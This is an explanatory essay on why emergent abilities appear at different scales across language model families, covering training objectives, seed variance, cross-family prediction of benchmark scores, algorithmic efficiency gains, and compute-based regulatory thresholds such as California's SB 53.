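Architecture can still matter by changing how much compute a model needs to reach a given loss. The experiment used ordinary GPT-style tokenizers, so their small effect doesn't rule out a large effect on the emoji movie task from a tokenizer that garbles emojis.

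### Changing the training objective

The training objective, like the data, can move a threshold. In *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute*, Tay, Wei and colleagues (2022) trained the finished PaLM models a little longer on the same data mixture with a different objective. PaLM had been trained only to predict the next token. For the 540B model, half of the extra training was on continuing a text after reading the first part in both directions, and half was on restoring missing passages. Tay and colleagues call the resulting models U-PaLM.

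The 0.1% in the title refers to the 540B model. The paper's compute figures for the 62B model rise from 295.7 to 298.7 zettaFLOPs (a zettaFLOP is 10²¹ operations), an increase of only about 1%.

They tested U-PaLM on 21 BIG-Bench tasks. Most of these were tasks on which PaLM 8B and 62B had stayed flat and PaLM 540B had jumped, and the rest were hard even for PaLM 540B. Several abilities now appeared in smaller models:

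- Crass ai, vitaminc fact verification, identify odd metaphor and understanding fables emerged at 62B instead of 540B.
- On snarks (detecting sarcasm) and understanding fables, U-PaLM 8B beat PaLM 62B.
- On navigate and geometric shapes, U-PaLM 8B beat PaLM 540B. On navigate, this is less impressive than it sounds, because PaLM 540B scored only 55.3% on a task with two possible answers.

None of these 21 tasks is among the 14, as expected, since PaLM 62B could already do the 14. GPT-3, LaMDA and PaLM all learned by next-token prediction, so the training objective can't explain the differences between them. U-PaLM is still relevant because it shows a threshold dropping from 540B to 62B within one family, with the same data and nearly the same compute.

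It is less clear which change was responsible, because the new objective came with a fresh learning-rate schedule and a new attention pattern that lets the model read the whole prompt in both directions. A stricter test would be to also train PaLM for the same number of extra steps on its old objective and compare the two models on the same 21 tasks.

### Repeating the same training run

A seed is the number that determines a model's random starting parameters and the random order of its training data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained many small models that differed only in their seeds. For one task, they trained 200 models of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

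At many sizes, some models mostly succeeded and the rest mostly failed. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size, but the most common result changed suddenly. Some runs succeeded at sizes well below the one where success became typical. A researcher who trained one model of each size would therefore probably see a sharp threshold, and its position would depend partly on luck.

Repeating this with large models would be very expensive, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it with Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba. They made 80 copies of the 0.5B model, reset the last attention layer and the output layer of each to different random values, and trained each copy on a mixture of news and MMLU questions.

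With 5% MMLU questions in the mixture, most copies scored near zero. With 10%, they split into one group near zero and another at 25% (chance) or above. With more than 20%, all 80 scored around chance or better. The larger 1.5B model already scored around chance or better at 10%.

A score near zero on a four-option test means that the model didn't give answers in the required format, so much of this split reflects learning the format rather than knowing the answers. Scoring by accuracy doesn't fully explain the split, because the copies also formed separate groups when Zhao and colleagues measured their loss on MMLU. Their general training loss, however, formed a single smooth cluster. This qualifies Du and colleagues' finding that models with the same loss perform alike, since models with similar general loss can still differ in whether they have a particular skill.

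In the PaLM comparison, a difference between two models isn't necessarily a difference between their families. Suppose PaLM 62B, GPT-3 and LaMDA were equally capable, and each independently had a probability q of acquiring a certain ability. The probability that only PaLM 62B acquired it would be q(1 − q)². This reaches a maximum of about 15% when q is one third, so luck is a serious possibility for any single task.

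It is harder to explain 14 tasks by luck, but how much harder depends on how many tasks there were on which only LaMDA, of the three models, beat chance. If luck were the whole explanation, there should be about 14 of those too. We can't count them from the lists in Wei and colleagues, which group together all tasks that emerged with GPT-3 or LaMDA, regardless of how PaLM 62B did on them.

If PaLM 62B and LaMDA differed on only these 14 tasks, the probability of PaLM doing better on all of them by chance would be 1 in 16,384, assuming the tasks are independent. But if LaMDA did better on 10 other tasks, the 14-to-10 split could easily be due to chance.

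The tasks are probably not independent either, because all of a model's scores come from the same training run. A run that happened to learn the multiple-choice format badly could fail many tasks at once, which would make the 14 tasks much weaker evidence than 14 independent results. Nobody knows how large these effects are at 62B parameters or more. The larger model was more consistent in Zhao and colleagues' MMLU experiment, but differences between runs should matter most when an ability is close to its threshold.

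## Comparisons across many released model families

Wei and colleagues compared only three models, and some of the differences between them may be due to chance. Comparing emergence thresholds across the many other model families that developers have released can show whether the PaLM result is part of a general pattern, and it requires no new training runs.

Comparing released model families can't show why their emergence thresholds differ, because new families, like PaLM, usually differ from earlier ones in several ways at once. With about 20 families and at least as many differences between them, no statistical method can reliably estimate how much each difference contributed.

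### Predicting BIG-Bench scores

Ye and colleagues trained a small neural network on some of their BIG-Bench records and tested how well it predicted the scores in the rest. The network's inputs were the model family, the number of parameters, the task and the number of solved examples in the prompt.

They measured its accuracy with R²:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here y is an actual score, ŷ is the predicted score, and ȳ is the average of the actual scores in the test set. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than predicting ȳ every time. The typical error in the table is the root mean square error, on a scale where scores run from 0 to 1.

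| Records held back for testing | Typical error | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Random records | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| All results of some families on some tasks | 0.08 | 0.86 |
| GPT-3's largest model | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| PaLM's largest model | 0.27 | 0.15 |

The 0.95 is high partly because much of the variation in scores comes from some tasks being easier than others. A formula that adds one number for the model to one number for the task reaches 0.71, even though it can't represent a model being unusually good at a particular task. Three of the six families are also versions of BIG-G (apparently Wei's LaMDA), and two of those are the same models sampled at different temperatures, so the network could often predict a model's score from that of a nearly identical one.

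An R² of 0.86 on unseen combinations of families and tasks is better evidence that families have a lot in common. But a threshold concerns how models compare on a single task, and within individual tasks the correlation between predicted and actual scores averaged only 0.62. In a similar test, Ye and colleagues found that the network often overestimated scores and sometimes predicted that an ability would emerge in a family where it did not. Such mistakes are to be expected if thresholds differ between families.

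The results for the largest models are the most relevant to whether a threshold can be predicted from smaller models. For PaLM 540B, the typical error of 0.27 is larger than the 0.25 difference between guessing on a four-option test and answering half the questions correctly. PaLM was probably harder to predict than GPT-3 because only two smaller PaLM models remained in the training data, and no other model in the records was close to its size.

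Adding a tenth of the large model's held-back results to the training data improved the predictions greatly, raising R² to 0.88 for GPT-3 and 0.68 for PaLM. These figures are for only one prediction method, and the network had no information about training tokens or compute. A better method might extrapolate more successfully.

### A common scale for different families

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) looked for a measure of capability that works across model families. They collected scores on eight standard benchmarks for 77 base models (models without later training to follow instructions) from 21 families. They then searched for weighted combinations of the scores, called components, that capture most of the differences between models.

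Three components explained about 97% of the variation. One of them, roughly a model's general ability, explained nearly 80% on its own. Of the other two, one mostly reflects reasoning, especially in maths and code, and the other mostly reflects programming.

Within each family, a component S rises roughly in line with the logarithm of training compute C:

S = θ × log₁₀(C) + ν

The rate θ and the offset ν differ between families. Ruan and colleagues use one curve per task, shared by all families, to predict a model's score from its components. So in their model a task requires the same capability in every family, but families need different amounts of compute to reach it. Du and colleagues' threshold is similar but uses loss in place of benchmark scores.

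Suppose a model family's capability is log₁₀(C) plus an offset, where C is compute in FLOPs, and a task requires a capability of 23. A family with an offset of 0 needs 10²³ FLOPs, while a family with an offset of 1 needs only 10²². Raising the offset by one lowers the compute threshold by a factor of ten.

By the same formula, PaLM 62B could beat LaMDA 137B, which used 1.91 times as much compute, if PaLM's offset were at least 0.28 higher than LaMDA's. It could beat GPT-3 if its offset were 0.03 higher than GPT-3's.

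Thresholds also depend on how quickly a family's capability rises with compute. Suppose another family's capability is 2 × log₁₀(C) − 22. It needs about three times as much compute as the zero-offset family for a task that requires a capability of 21, but only about a third as much for one that requires 23, so neither family has the lower threshold on every task.

Ruan and colleagues find something similar with chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. Microsoft's Phi models, trained on synthetic text, start to benefit from it at much lower compute than other families, but their gains grow more slowly with scale.

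### Five models with similar compute

In the data Ruan and colleagues collected, some models with similar compute have very different scores. The table shows five models from their data, with scores on two tests where guessing gives 25%. The last column is calculated from the Chinchilla loss formula with its published constants.

| Model | Developer | Training tokens | Compute (FLOPs) | MMLU | HellaSwag | Predicted loss |
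|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-66B | Meta | 0.18T | 7.1 × 10²² | 27.0% | 76.3% | 2.06 |
| Falcon-7B | TII, Abu Dhabi | 1.5T | 6.3 × 10²² | 27.8% | 78.1% | 2.03 |
| Gemma-2B | Google | 6.0T | 7.2 × 10²² | 41.8% | 71.8% | 2.08 |
| Llama-13B | Meta | 1.0T | 7.8 × 10²² | 47.6% | 80.9% | 2.02 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | Alibaba | 2.4T | 5.8 × 10²² | 56.5% | 71.6% | 2.05 |

OPT-66B barely beats chance on MMLU, while Qwen1.5-4B gets more than half the questions right with a sixteenth of the parameters and less compute. Training budget explains little of this gap. Gemma-2B has the highest predicted loss of the five models, yet it scores 14 points higher than Falcon-7B.

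PaLM 62B's lead over larger models is therefore not unusual. The gaps between these later families are, if anything, more striking, because a model in one family scores near chance at a level of compute where a model in another does well.

The order on HellaSwag is very different, with Qwen1.5-4B last. Mayilvahanan and colleagues saw the same kind of reversal when they changed only the training data. Some of the MMLU gap may also come from training data that included the test questions or very similar text. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that they do not account for this.

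### Emergent tasks on the common scale

Ruan and colleagues also tested their method on four BIG-Bench tasks from Wei's emergent group: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, word unscrambling and Persian question answering. The Persian task appears to be parsinlu qa, one of the 14.

For the two language tasks, they fitted the curves on 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama-2 7B (8.4 × 10²² FLOPs) and predicted the scores of 30 models above that limit. Many models below the limit were already nearly perfect at arithmetic, so they cut it to a quarter for the arithmetic tasks. They also removed GSM8K, a set of maths problems, from the benchmarks used for prediction.

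On all four tasks, the predictions followed the held-out scores well and were much more accurate than predictions from compute alone. Ruan and colleagues published their formulas in May 2024 and later tested them on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, where the predictions were also good. The method did less well on an additional task, transliterating into the phonetic alphabet, where it predicted that scores would rise but not exactly how.

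The fitted curves are smooth but steep. On the Persian task, a model that starts at 1% on the normalized scale rises to 9%, then 51%, then 91% with successive tenfold increases in Llama-2-equivalent compute. PaLM's three sizes are about eight times apart in compute, so a curve like this could easily look like a sudden jump.

The curve for the Persian task is also relevant to the suggestion that multilingual data helped PaLM. The curve's largest weights are on GSM8K (2.89) and MMLU (2.08), while the weight on XWinograd, a multilingual test, is only 0.66. This is evidence that general ability matters more for the task than multilingual skill, but it is mild because XWinograd contains no Persian and benchmark scores are so closely correlated that individual weights don't mean much.

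These results are compatible with the R² of 0.15 for PaLM 540B because the two methods use different information. Ruan and colleagues predict a large model's score on a task from the same model's scores on other benchmarks, so someone must train and test the large model first. Their method can estimate whether a finished model has passed a threshold, but a developer can't use it to predict a new family's threshold without first training enough smaller models to estimate the family's rate and offset.

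### How far capability at fixed compute has moved

Offsets tend to rise over time as developers find better data and training methods. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly. They placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale of capability and difficulty, then modelled capability as:

capability = k × ln(C) + b

The term b plays the same role as the offset. The estimate of k is 0.168, the average across three Llama families in which data and methods stay the same while compute changes. Among models at the frontier of capability, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

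At fixed compute, capability rose by about 0.3 units a year. The frontier advanced by 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Slightly more than half of that progress would therefore have happened without any growth in compute.

The estimate is very uncertain because it depends heavily on k. The original Llama models imply that required compute falls fivefold a year, while Llama 2 implies fourfold and Llama 3.1 twentyfold. Ho and colleagues give an overall range of 1 to 50.

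At a sixfold efficiency gain per year, about four months of progress would cancel LaMDA's 1.91-fold compute advantage over PaLM 62B. The rate comes mostly from later models, so it may not apply to 2021 and 2022. Still, outperforming LaMDA didn't require an extraordinary improvement in PaLM's data or methods.

The model also assumes that an improvement helps equally at every scale. Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help more in larger training runs. In his made-up example, a new design improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOPs and 4 at 10²⁵. If real improvements follow this pattern, two families could have similar thresholds on easy tasks and very different ones on hard tasks, and small experiments would underestimate the difference.

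More recent evidence from Anthropic also suggests that compute is a poor guide to capability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ FLOPs.

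Kaplan was responding to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that labs set common limits based partly on pre-training loss. Loss usefully reflects better data and methods as well as compute. But Kaplan notes that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, among other things.

### Rules based on training compute

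Some laws apply only to models above a certain amount of training compute. If model families differ in how much capability they get from the same compute, a fixed compute limit will cover some weak models and miss some strong ones.

Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, so fixed compute thresholds are likely to fail. She recommended thresholds that change over time, combined with other measures of risk.

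Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute limits in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), but only as a first filter. Developers can estimate compute before training starts, and it is cheap to measure and correlates with capability. Regulators can then use more detailed tests to decide which models above the limit need precautions.

This works well for weak models above the limit, because later tests can clear them, but much less well for strong models below it, because no one is required to test those. A first filter therefore has to be set low enough to catch models from the most efficient developers, even though this means checking more models that turn out to be harmless.

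California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, shows the difficulty. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic's figure also includes reinforcement learning. If so, most Claude models released in 2026 fall below the law's threshold.

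Anthropic supported SB 53 and called 10²⁶ FLOPs a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended a limit of 10²⁵, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says in the report that the change may affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because Anthropic believes it trains its models more efficiently. He also argues that rules should consider what models can do.

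A limit of 10²⁵ would also become outdated. By Ho and colleagues' central estimate, a capability that took 10²⁶ FLOPs in January 2026 would take only 10²⁵ by about April 2027. This tenfold drop would take seven months at the fast end of their range and would never happen at the slow end. SB 53 allows for some adjustment by requiring California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definition every year from 2027.
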